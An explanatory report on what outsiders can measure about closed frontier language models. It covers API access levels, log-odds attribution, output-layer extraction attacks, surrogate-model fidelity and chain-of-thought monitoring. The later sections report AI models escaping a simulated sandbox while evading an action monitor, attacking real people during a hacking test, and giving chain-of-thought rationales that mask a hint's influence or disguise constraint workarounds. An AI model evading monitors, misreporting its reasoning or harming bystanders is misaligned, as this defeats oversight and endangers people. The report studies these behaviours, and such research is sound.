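# Interpretability on frontier AI models: what outsiders can measure, what transfers from open models, and what limits analysis at scale

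## What interpretability methods need and what closed models expose

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a model arrives at its outputs. For language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, this mostly means working out what the numbers a model computes between receiving a text and producing the next word represent. Researchers developed most of the methods on small models that anyone can download. People most want explanations of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, but most of these are closed. Outsiders can use OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini only through a product or an API, a service that accepts text over the internet and sends text back. For open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen, developers publish the weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers that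 training adjusts and that determine what the model computes.

### Size and access

A frontier model can be hard to study because it is large or because its owner restricts access to it, and the two problems are easily confused. The largest open-weight models, including Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, have trillions of parameters. At one byte per parameter, a trillion parameters alone fill a terabyte of memory, several times what one graphics processor holds. Studying such a model therefore takes a cluster of machines and people who know how to run one, but a laboratory that can afford this can inspect any number inside the model. A small closed model such as GPT-6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest in OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, would probably be fairly easy to analyse, but outsiders cannot see its internal numbers, whatever hardware they have.

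Even an open model can be too large for researchers to run themselves. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven models, eight of them open, to see when an open model can stand in for a closed one. The team works at Meta, which makes Llama, but lacked the computing power to run the 70-billion-parameter Llama models itself and used a hosting service instead. It measured internal signals on five of the eight open models.

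This distinction affects who can test whether a method works on a frontier model. If a method works on a Llama with 8 billion parameters, anyone with enough hardware can try it on Kimi K3 and find out whether it still works at that scale. Only Anthropic, or someone it gives access, can run the same test on Claude. Everyone else has to reason by analogy from results on other models. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) reports, from interviews with AI researchers, that lack of access had led some to drop projects, including projects on behaviours that only the most capable systems show. Weaker open models can't be used for those projects because they don't show the behaviours. Open-weight models have improved a great deal since 2023, so some of those projects may be feasible now.

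### From text to probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that processes text in layers. The software first splits the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and looks up a list of numbers for each token, typically several thousand of them. Each layer then does two things. Its attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and its other part, the MLP, works on each token's list separately. Neither part overwrites the list. Each reads it, computes a new list of the same length and adds that on, so after $L$ layers the result is a running sum:

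$$h^{(L)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $h^{(0)}$ is the starting list, and $a^{(l)}$ and $m^{(l)}$ are what attention and the MLP add at layer $l$. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An activation is the list of numbers the model produces at one layer for one token.

At the end the model rescales the last token's list to a standard size; call the result $z$. The model also holds a list $u_t$ for every token $t$ in its vocabulary. Multiplying $z$ and $u_t$ number by number and adding up gives $z \cdot u_t$, the token's logit, which is its raw score as the next token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. In logarithms this is simply

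$$\log P(t) = z \cdot u_t - C$$

where $C$ is the same for every token. The software then draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again for the next.

An outsider who sees a few log-probabilities cannot recover $C$, and so cannot recover the logits. But as Chlenski and colleagues point out, $C$ cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another:

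$$\log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No}) = z \cdot (u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}})$$

This difference is the log-odds. Suppose an API reports 74% for "Yes" and 10% for "No". The natural logarithms are −0.30 and −2.30, so the log-odds are 2.0. This equals the gap between the two logits inside the model, even though the API returned no logits and the remaining 16% went to other tokens. Log-odds therefore measure the internal state, but they only give the position of $z$, a list of thousands of numbers, along one direction. A change of any size at right angles to that direction leaves the log-odds the same.

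Someone who can read the residual stream can see how the model's answer develops across layers. Because the stream is a sum, the final readout also works on the partial sum after any earlier layer. This method, called the logit lens, is one of the least compute-intensive in the field, although readings from early layers are often hard to interpret.

### Five methods that work on activations

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one property. To build a probe for truth, a researcher records a layer's activations on a thousand true and a thousand false statements, then fits a weight for each number in the activations so that the weighted sum is high for the true statements. A probe that works on new statements shows that the information is present at that layer, but not that the model uses it.

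Researchers use steering vectors to test whether a model uses a property represented in its activations. A common method is to average the activations on examples that have the property, such as politeness, and subtract the average on examples that lack it. The researcher then adds the resulting vector to the residual stream while the model writes and checks whether the replies become more polite.

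In activation patching, researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of". They copy the activation at a chosen layer and token from the first run into the second, and measure how far the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. A large shift means the activation carried the information that separates the two prompts.

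A sparse autoencoder is a second network that can find features in a model's activations without researchers choosing a property to look for in advance. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, where each feature is a direction that ideally represents a recognisable concept. Training rewards it for reproducing the activation accurately and for using few features at a time. People or another language model then name each feature based on the texts where it is active, and these names can easily be wrong.

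A circuit is a set of internal components that together carry out a particular computation, such as copying a name from earlier in a sentence. Finding one usually requires patching many components one at a time. A gradient measures how much the output would change if a given number inside the model changed slightly. Gradients shorten the search because a single pass can estimate this effect for every component at once.

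All five need access that no ordinary customer of a closed model has, but they need different kinds. A probe only has to read activations, while patching has to read them in one run and write them into another. Bucknall and Trager found that interpretability is among the areas of AI research that need the most access, because it often requires both inspecting and modifying a model's internals.

### Which access permits which method

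Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, took the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing. With black-box access, a user can send inputs and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, for example sampling probabilities or some activations. White-box access gives full access to the weights, activations and gradients, and lets the user train the model further. Chlenski and colleagues use "black-box" more loosely, for measurements that need only log-probabilities, which count as grey-box under the definitions above.

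The table below combines this scheme with Bucknall and Trager's more detailed one, which treats sampling from a model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals and modifying them as separate kinds of access.

| Access | What the outsider gets | Methods it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Prompts in, sampled text out | Test sets, hand-written attacks, attacks developed on open models, estimating probabilities by repeated sampling |
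| Log-probabilities | Scores for the chosen token and perhaps a few alternatives | Log-odds, precise measurement of how the answer shifts when part of the prompt is removed, attacks guided by probabilities |
| Fine-tuning through an API | A copy of the model trained further on the outsider's examples, with the weights still held by the provider | Searching for dormant capabilities, testing how easily training changes behaviour |
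| Reading activations | The numbers at chosen layers and tokens | Linear probes, training sparse autoencoders, the logit lens if the provider also supplies the final readout |
| Changing activations | The ability to overwrite or add to those numbers while the model runs | Steering, activation patching (together with reading), switching features on and off |
| Weights and gradients | The whole model | All of the above, full circuit analysis, gradient-based attacks, fine-tuning towards any objective |

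The kinds of access in these rows do not strictly build on one another. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as a white-box technique, but providers can sell a restricted form of it as an ordinary service. Google, for instance, tells customers in its Gemini migration guide to run a new tuning job for each new version if they use supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). These customers change the model's weights without seeing them, and may not see log-probabilities either.

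The first three rows concern only a model's behaviour, even when the measurements are precise. All five interpretability methods in the previous section need the kinds of access listed below those rows. Chlenski and colleagues observe that the APIs of most widely used language models offer log-probabilities at best. By December 2026, the most capable models mostly did not offer even those.

### What the Claude, GPT and Gemini APIs return

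Claude returns little besides text. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a documentation page for programmers who call Claude with OpenAI's software, lists the request for log-probabilities as "ignored" and the matching response field as "always empty". The page describes this compatibility layer and doesn't cover everything in Claude's own API, but Chlenski and colleagues left Claude out of their study because it exposes no log-probabilities to users at all. Through the same layer, Claude 4.7 and later models reject any temperature below 1. Temperature controls how varied the random draw of tokens is, and a low value would make answers nearly repeatable. Each request also returns exactly one answer, so estimating how likely Claude is to answer "Yes" requires asking many times and counting. Anthropic's own API offers a summary of the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes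 out before its answer, but the compatibility layer provides none of it.

Whether a GPT model returns log-probabilities depends on the model and its reasoning setting. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, a reference page for its API, lists them among the optional outputs. But OpenAI's GPT-6 guide tells developers to remove the log-probability settings unless reasoning effort is set to "none", which makes the model answer without reasoning first. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that option, while GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in the guide, do not. (The guide does not cover the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.) Among the models in the guide, log-probabilities are therefore available only from ones less capable than Astra, and only with reasoning turned off, which is not the usual mode. Terra, for example, reasons at medium effort by default, so what a researcher learns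 from its log-probabilities about how likely it is to give one answer over another may not hold when it reasons. The API can also return the reasoning tokens, but they are encrypted, so a program can send them back with the next request but nobody outside OpenAI can read them.

Chlenski and colleagues excluded the GPT-5 family for the same reason as Claude. That matches what developers report for the original GPT-5, but in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users obtained some log-probabilities from GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.4. The feature was unreliable. Requests to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 failed with a server error when one tester asked for two or more alternatives per token, although another user later got twenty from GPT-5.4. These failures matter because calculating log-odds requires the log-probabilities of both answers. Someone who sees only the 74%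 for "Yes" in the earlier example has to assume that the other 26% went to "No", and would compute log-odds of about 1.05 instead of the true 2.0.

Google's blog post *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on its cloud platform and announced that "The model's reasoning is no longer a black box." That was an overstatement, because log-probabilities are scores at the very end of the computation. Google has since withdrawn them from newer models. *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post by J_Kvt on Google's developer forum, reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash returned none, although Gemini 2.5 Flash had. A reply, apparently from Google staff, said this is intended for all 3.x models.

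The interface has changed in the same direction. A developer moving to Google's newer Interactions API found no log-probability settings in it and reported this in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*. According to The Decoder's *Google makes Interactions API the default interface for Gemini models and agents*, that API is now the standard way to reach Gemini, though the old one still works. In its migration guide for Gemini 4, the current generation, Google tells developers to remove temperature and the other sampling controls, requests for several candidate answers, and prefilled turns, in which the user writes the opening of the model's reply. The guide does not mention log-probabilities, so it does not settle whether they have returned, though that would be surprising given these removals.

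That leaves the Gemini 2.5 models, which Google is phasing out. On 18 September 2026, Google restricted them to customers who had already used them. According to the copy of Google's changelog in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, since 1 December Google has automatically redirected requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. A researcher who reruns an old experiment under either old name is now measuring a different model. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is still available and is the only Gemini model in the surrogate-fidelity study, so only existing customers could still try to repeat that part of the work. In 2023, Bucknall and Trager asked providers to keep old versions available for research and to let researchers see logits.

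### Why developers hold internals back

Bucknall and Trager attribute the closed release of frontier models to commercial concerns and growing worry about misuse. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run it without paying, sell it, or train away its refusals, and the developer cannot take the weights back. A provider that gave weights to outside researchers would therefore depend on every researcher's computer security. Casper and colleagues also treat leaks as an obstacle, and describe an arrangement in which auditors can run any analysis on a model but cannot copy its weights.

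Activations and log-probabilities reveal less about a model than its weights do, but they still make it easier to imitate. A competitor who trains a copy on the model's outputs learns more from the probabilities of twenty candidate tokens than from the one token that was sampled. That may be why log-probabilities are disappearing from the newest models, but this is a guess, because the reply on Google's forum contained no explanation.

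## What can be learned through an API alone

If an API still returns log-probabilities, an outsider can use them to measure how much each part of a prompt contributed to a yes-or-no answer. The log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No" gives the log-odds, which equal $\ell = z \cdot v$. Here $z$ is the model's final vector for the last token, after rescaling, and $v = u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}}$ is the difference between the output vectors of the two answers. Since $v$ is the same for every prompt, any difference in log-odds between two prompts comes from a difference in $z$.

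Probabilities measure internal changes less well than log-odds do. A change that adds 0.41 to the log-odds raises the probability of "Yes" from 50% to 60%, but from 98% to only 98.7%. Someone who compared the percentages would conclude that there was hardly any internal change in the second case, although $z$ moved equally far along $v$ in both.

### Deleting one sentence at a time

In leave-one-out attribution, a researcher removes one piece of the prompt, runs the model again, and records how much the log-odds change. Suppose a prompt contains a short passage about a museum and asks whether it opens on Mondays. With the whole passage, the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.90 and "No" 0.10, so the log-odds are $\ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20$. When the researcher deletes the sentence "In summer the museum opens every day", the probabilities become 0.60 and 0.40, and the log-odds fall to 0.41.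 The attribution of that sentence is 2.20 − 0.41 = 1.79, which means that including it multiplies the odds of "Yes" by six, from 1.5 to 1 to 9 to 1.

Attributions can also be negative. If deleting "The café is closed on Mondays" raises the probability of "Yes" to 0.95, the log-odds rise to 2.94 and the sentence has an attribution of −0.75. The sentence had pushed the model toward "No", perhaps because the model partly treated the café's closure as the museum's.

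The same geometry applies to the change. If the deletion changes the final list by $\Delta z$, then

$$\Delta \ell = \Delta z \cdot v = \lVert \Delta z \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $\Delta z$ and $v$. An attribution can therefore be small for two very different reasons: the deletion hardly changed the model's internal state, or it changed the state a lot in directions that don't affect the choice between "Yes" and "No". An outsider can't tell which. Chlenski and colleagues could, on open models, and most of the cosines they measured were close to zero. The highest were around 0.4. Even at 0.4, the part of the change that lies along $v$ makes up only 16% of its squared length, so log-odds miss most of what a deletion does inside the model.

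The procedure requires few API calls when it deletes sentences or similar segments rather than single words. Chlenski and colleagues applied it to closed GPT and Gemini models as well as open ones, using BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions that each come with a passage. The 3,270 prompts yielded 27,516 segment deletions, so a model needed fewer than ten calls per prompt on average. Deleting single words would have taken 476,154 calls per model, so the team tested a random 10,000 of them.

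Log-odds work best when the model has to choose from a short list of answers, though a researcher still has to add up the probabilities of variants such as "Yes" and "yes". With free-form text, there is no obvious pair of answers to compare, and Chlenski and colleagues expect many more of the necessary scores to be missing. This is a serious restriction because most people use these models for free-form text.

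Deleting sentences to measure their influence can give misleading attributions. If two sentences both state that the museum opens on Mondays, removing either one may leave the answer unchanged, so both get an attribution near zero even though the answer depends on them. Removing a sentence can also make the passage read oddly, and the model may react to that. A deletion can also change both the residual stream and the scaling factor applied at the end of the model, and the API shows only the combined effect. In the open models, the rescaling effect was between 6% and 16% as large as the direct effect, which is small enough to ignore for a sentence with an attribution of 1.79.

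Leave-one-out attribution provides causal evidence about a closed model because the researcher changes the input and observes the result. It identifies which parts of the prompt mattered to that model. Another model that gives the same answer may rely on different parts.

### Counting answers instead

For models that return no log-probabilities, such as Claude and GPT-6 Astra, a researcher has to send the same prompt many times and count the answers. Suppose the true probability of "Yes" is $p$ and the researcher draws $n$ answers. The standard error of the estimated log-odds, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is approximately

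$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{100 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}} \approx 0.33$$

for 100 answers at $p = 0.9$. A 95% confidence interval around 2.20 then runs from about 1.55 to 2.85, which in probabilities is 82% to 95%.

An attribution compares two such estimates, so their errors combine. With 100 answers to each version of the prompt, the standard error for the museum sentence is about 0.39, which is small enough to detect an attribution of 1.79 but too large to detect one of 0.2. If "Yes" stays near 90%, reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes about 2,200 answers to each version. For a passage of eight sentences, that is roughly 20,000 calls, compared with nine when log-probabilities are available.

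Counting sampled answers is unreliable for estimating log-odds when one answer is very probable. If "Yes" has a probability of 99.9%, there is a 90% chance that 100 answers contain no "No", and the estimated log-odds are then infinite. Log-probabilities would easily distinguish 99.9% from 99.99% (log-odds of 6.9 and 9.2).

Sampled frequencies match the model's own probabilities only at a temperature of 1. The software divides every logit by the temperature before it computes the probabilities, so a temperature of 0.5 doubles the log-odds and would turn a 90% "Yes" into nearly 99%. Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface rejects temperatures below 1 for recent Claude models, but this does not interfere with estimating probabilities from samples.

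When the model reasons before it answers, the count estimates something else. Each run produces a different reasoning text $r$, and the frequency of "Yes" approaches an average over all of them:

$$P(\text{Yes}) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(\text{Yes} \mid r)$$

If half of the reasoning texts lead to a near-certain "Yes" and the other half to a near-certain "No", the sampled log-odds are about zero, even though the model was never undecided when it answered. The equation $\ell = z \cdot v$ holds for each run separately but no longer describes the average. The average is probably the more useful number for predicting what the model will do, but it is no longer a meaningful measurement of an internal state.

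### When outsiders recovered an output layer

For a short time, outsiders could learn more through APIs than anyone had intended. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) worked out the width of several closed OpenAI models, meaning how many numbers each list in the residual stream contains. They also recovered almost the entire last layer of two of these models.

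The output vectors $u_t$ of all tokens in the vocabulary form a table $W$ with one row per token and $h$ columns, where $h$ is the width. The complete list of logits for a prompt is $Wz$. This list has one number per token, often around 100,000 in total, but the model computes them all from the $h$ numbers in $z$. In a toy model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of 5, each prompt produces five logits, but all these lists of five lie on one plane, so any third list is a weighted sum of two others that point in different directions. In general, the number of linearly independent lists, called the rank, never exceeds $h$. Someone can therefore find the width by collecting the logits for more than $h$ prompts and computing the rank.

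Rounding errors blur this in practice, so Carlini and colleagues looked for the point where the singular values drop sharply to almost zero. Singular values measure how much the lists vary in each independent direction. The researchers first checked the method on open models. It gave the correct width of 8,192 for LLaMA 65B, but 757 instead of 768 for GPT-2 Small, because at ordinary precision that model barely uses eleven of its dimensions.

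They then found that OpenAI's ada and babbage have widths of 1,024 and 2,048, which nobody outside the company had been able to confirm, and extracted both models' output tables for under $20. For gpt-3.5-turbo they recovered only the width, which OpenAI confirmed and asked them not to publish, and they estimated that extracting the full table would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI had approved the extraction, and they deleted the data afterwards. They also used the same scores to determine which of two common rescaling methods ada and babbage use.

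The recovered table has a built-in ambiguity. Take any invertible $h \times h$ table of numbers $G$. Then

$$Wz = (WG)(G^{-1}z)$$

so a model with the output table $WG$ and the internal list $G^{-1}z$ produces exactly the same logits. Carlini and colleagues recovered $WG$ for some unknown $G$, and they proved that nobody can determine $W$ exactly from the logits of a transformer. An interpretability researcher who wanted to compare the directions of two output vectors would be in trouble, because a general $G$ changes the angles between them. In theory the ambiguity can be narrowed to a rotation or reflection, which preserves angles, but the authors had no efficient algorithm for doing so.

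Every earlier layer stayed hidden. The rank argument doesn't apply to those layers because the steps between them are non-linear, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover anything beyond the last layer. In LLaMA 65B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the output table holds about 262 million numbers, or 0.4% of the model. It converts the final internal state into a score for each token. The other 99.6% includes attention and the MLPs, which do the computation that interpretability researchers want to explain.

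OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response, which is one documented case of providers restricting access to token scores for security reasons. The attack needed both log-probabilities and a setting that let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. The paper's suggested defences included removing that setting, forbidding users from combining it with log-probabilities, and adding noise to the scores.

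### Written reasoning as evidence

A model's chain of thought looks like a much more direct source than any of these measurements, and the transformer's structure gives a good reason to take it seriously. Information moves up through the layers and forward to later tokens, never back down. If the top layer produces an intermediate result, the bottom layer can use it only after the model has written it out as a token and read it in again. A model with 80 layers can therefore do at most 80 layers' worth of consecutive steps without writing anything. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) makes this argument in terms of working memory and concludes that any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps has to pass through the written text.

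How much this helps depends on how difficult a problem a model can solve within those layers, and that has increased quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had models answer mathematics problems without written working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The models AISI had tested earlier could only solve problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes or less. A model that can do this much without writing has less need to write its reasoning down, and on easier tasks the text before the answer may contribute little to the answer.

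OpenAI examined the chain of thought itself. In a post before Astra's release, it described models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". OpenAI is less confident in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model. The card compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, using tests from *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues. In these tests, a second model, the monitor, reads the chain of thought and answers a question about what the first model did. In some tests, the researchers add a hint to the prompt and check whether the monitor can detect that the hint influenced the answer. In others, the monitor has to identify the steps of a solution or predict a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

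Monitors did worse on Astra's reasoning than on Sol's at most lengths of text. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra writing less, and more often writing nothing or almost nothing, so the evidence is missing. The difference was especially large at medium reasoning effort. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote more.

The gap did not close everywhere, and the exceptions are more worrying for anyone who wants to use written reasoning as an explanation. In a set of health questions, researchers added a patient's opinion to the prompt. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave a rationale that looked independent of it. A reader would come away with the wrong explanation, even from a longer text. In impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary code restructuring, while Sol more openly described it as bypassing the constraint. OpenAI does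 not regard Astra's wording as proof of deliberate concealment.

Monitors that see none of a model's reasoning have produced mixed results. On OpenAI's tests, such monitors did better with Astra than with Sol, in some cases because Astra's final answers more often mentioned the hint that had influenced them. AISI, however, had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, while a monitor checked only their actions. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Seeing everything a model did therefore provides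 less assurance than it did a year ago, at least for short sequences of actions.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the AISI paper behind these tests, concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the team expected. The structural argument could also stop applying if companies adopt architectures that feed internal numbers back into the model without first turning them into text. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, warns about such architectures and wants companies to publish externally verified information on whether their models can reason this way, which API customers cannot check directly.

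Most customers see at most a summary of the chain of thought. If the summary doesn't mention the patient's opinion, the reader can't tell whether the full chain of thought did. Evaluators sometimes get more access. Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that tests AI models, ten business days of API access with visible reasoning to assess Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release (METR, 2026).

Outsiders can at least check a model's stated reason against its behaviour. Suppose a model explains its answer about the museum by citing the opening hours. If deleting the opening hours changes the log-odds of the answer by 0.1, but deleting the user's remark "I'm fairly sure it's open" changes them by 1.79, the explanation is at best incomplete. OpenAI's hint tests use the same logic, which doesn't require access to the model's internals.

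### Asking the model afterwards

A researcher can also ask the model why it did something. The model generates its answer in a new run on the transcript, and it can easily produce a plausible explanation whether or not that explanation matches the computation behind the original behavior.

A model's answers can differ from its actions, as an incident at AISI showed. During a test of hacking skills in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said an attack would harm real people when the researchers asked it directly.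 They found similar results in models from other companies.

An outsider who had only asked the question would have predicted the wrong behaviour. Self-reports are useful for generating hypotheses to test with deletions and repeated trials, but I would not count self-reports as independent confirmation.

### What fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning a closed model through its API lets a researcher observe how readily the model learns something, which prompting can't show. Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of chemistry problems, and 80% after training on fifty worked answers. Fifty answers can't teach much chemistry, so the model probably already had most of the knowledge and failed to use it. The researcher also needs a control, such as a second copy of the model trained on fifty answers about history. If that copy also reaches 80%, the training probably changed something general, such as the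 format of the answers or the willingness to attempt the problems.

Researchers can learn little from the results about where the knowledge was or what the training changed. The provider chooses the training method, may reject some of the examples, and keeps the new weights. Carlini and colleagues suggested that someone who could recover the last layer before and after fine-tuning might infer details of the provider's method from whether that layer had changed. They did not test this, and providers have since made the layer harder to recover. A fine-tuned copy also differs from the public model, so if the copy behaves badly, the researcher still has to show that the original would too.

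### Questions that need internal access

A model asked "What is the capital of the country where the Colosseum stands?" might first retrieve "Italy" and then look up its capital, or it might have learned a direct association between the Colosseum and Rome. Both routes produce "Rome" and depend on the word "Colosseum", so leave-one-out attribution gives the same result for each. A researcher can narrow the possibilities by asking about obscure buildings that texts rarely mention together with a capital. Success on those questions would favour the two-step route, but it wouldn't reveal the layer at which "Italy" appears or whether the model used the same route for the Colosseum. Researchers have to read and change the model's activations to find that out.

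Some differences between models can't be detected with any number of queries. For example, the output table can be recovered only up to the ambiguity $G$, because two models related by $G$ return identical probabilities for every prompt even though their internal numbers differ. That difference is harmless, since it amounts to a change of coordinates, but in general two models with identical outputs may compute them by different steps.

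Log-odds also can't show what a model represents but doesn't use for its answer. If a model represents that a user is a child, or that a document is forged, in directions at right angles to $v$, the choice between "Yes" and "No" will not reflect it. The same is true of a model's unspoken belief that it is being tested. Anthropic scored this belief for Claude Mythos 5.2 from internal readouts, as cheema describes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), but customers can't repeat that measurement through an API alone.

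## When an open model can explain a closed one

Researchers who cannot see inside a closed model (the target) often study an open one (the surrogate) and assume the findings carry over. Chlenski and colleagues tested this assumption and found that two models often give the same answers while relying on different parts of the prompt. A correct explanation of the surrogate can therefore be wrong for the target.

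Simpler models have the same problem. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) compared several kinds, such as tree-based and linear models, on 24 datasets. Models with identical predictive behaviour could assign importance to quite different features, especially when one was tree-based and the other linear. Language models resemble each other more than tree-based and linear models do, so their explanations might agree better.

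### Four measures of agreement

Chlenski and colleagues mostly measure agreement with $r^2$, the squared correlation between two lists of numbers. It ranges from 0, when the lists have no linear relationship, to 1, when a straight line converts one exactly into the other. It ignores differences in scale, which matters here because GPT-4.1's log-odds exceed 30 on some questions while those of Llama 3.1 8B stay below 10.

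Let $\ell_S(x)$ be the surrogate's log-odds for prompt $x$, and $\Delta\ell_S(x,i)$ the change in them that results from deleting segment $i$, which is that segment's leave-one-out attribution. Let $m_S(x,i)$ be some measurement inside the surrogate for the same segment. With $T$ for the target, the four measures are:

$$\begin{aligned}
F_{\text{pred}} &= r^2(\ell_S,\ \ell_T) \\
F_{\text{attr}} &= r^2(\Delta\ell_S,\ \Delta\ell_T) \\
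F_{\text{mech}} &= r^2(m_S,\ m_T) \\
F_{\text{cross}} &= r^2(m_S,\ \Delta\ell_T)
\end{aligned}$$

Prediction fidelity shows whether the surrogate and the target tend towards the same answers. Attribution fidelity shows whether the same segments influence both models' answers in the same direction. Mechanistic fidelity compares an internal measurement in one model with the same measurement in the other. Cross-level fidelity shows whether an internal measurement in the surrogate predicts which segments influence the target's answers.

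If a closed target returns log-probabilities, an outsider can compute all of these except mechanistic fidelity, which requires access to the internals of both models. Cross-level fidelity is closest to what interpretability researchers want from a surrogate.

The team used three kinds of internal measurement. The first two, the size of the internal response, $\lVert\Delta z\rVert$, and its alignment with the answer direction, $\cos\theta$, come from the earlier attribution formula. The third is attention weights, which set how strongly each token draws on each earlier one.

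### What agrees and what doesn't

The study covers four sizes of Qwen 2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion parameters), four Llama models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which makes 55 pairs. The team counted the three larger Llamas as closed and used them through a hosting service. That leaves five open models and six "closed" ones, three of which other researchers could inspect internally.

Besides BoolQ, the team used three other sets of questions. WinoGrande questions give two options for filling a blank in a sentence. ANLI questions are about whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and come in three rounds of increasing difficulty. RACE questions test reading comprehension and have four options. Because ANLI and RACE questions have more than two possible answers, the team replaced $r^2$ with a generalisation called the RV coefficient, and the values in those columns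 are not comparable with the others.

| Median agreement between models | BoolQ, sentences | BoolQ, single words | WinoGrande | ANLI, three rounds | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.718 | 0.719 | 0.224 | 0.443–0.531 | 0.791 |
| Attribution | 0.451 | 0.168 | 0.152 | 0.265–0.308 | 0.334 |
| Size of internal response | 0.843 | 0.538 | 0.668 | 0.864–0.881 | 0.777 |
| Alignment with the answer direction | 0.201 | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.080–0.095 | 0.094 |
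| Average attention | 0.904 | 0.801 | 0.852 | 0.948–0.950 | 0.905 |
| One model's attention against another's attributions | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.011–0.016 | 0.044 |

Prediction fidelity was higher than attribution fidelity in 360 of 385 comparisons. The BoolQ medians were somewhat lower for pairs of one open and one closed model, at 0.669 for prediction and 0.404 for attribution. Choosing a surrogate from the target's own family helped only a little, with attribution fidelity on BoolQ at 0.489 within families and 0.439 across them.

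The attention results most weaken the case for treating similar internals as evidence of similar reasoning. Models distribute their attention over a prompt in nearly the same way (0.904), yet one model's attention explains 0.2% of the variation in another's attributions. This is partly because attributions can be negative, while attention weights can't. When the team ignored the sign of the attributions, attention explained about 20% of the variation in their size, or 12–14% when only sentences from the passage were counted.

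The size of the internal response is a better guide. On passage sentences, the surrogate's response explained 42.5% of the variation in the size of another model's attributions. Over all segments it explained only 10.8%, because deleting part of the system prompt changes the internal state a lot but barely affects the answer. The abstract of Chlenski and colleagues' earlier ICML version described both response size and attention as "only weakly predictive" of attributions. The November 2026 abstract mentions only attention.

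Those system-prompt deletions also inflate the 0.843 in the table. On passage sentences, agreement on response size falls to 0.599 and agreement on alignment to 0.137. So two models agree fairly well on how much a sentence matters internally, but poorly on whether the change from deleting it points towards the answer. The team also read out attributions at every layer of the five open models. Agreement stayed below about 0.08 for the first half of the layers and reached 0.40 at the last layer. Random directions of the same length gave 0.11 at that layer, so roughly a quarter of the final agreement does not depend on the question.

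A much larger comparison of open models is consistent with this. In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) measured how much attention each token receives in 67 models, weighted by what each attention head passes on. A typical model's ranking of tokens correlated at 0.87 with the consensus of the others. For 16 models, they also used gradients to estimate how strongly each token influences the output, and the correlation was 0.77.

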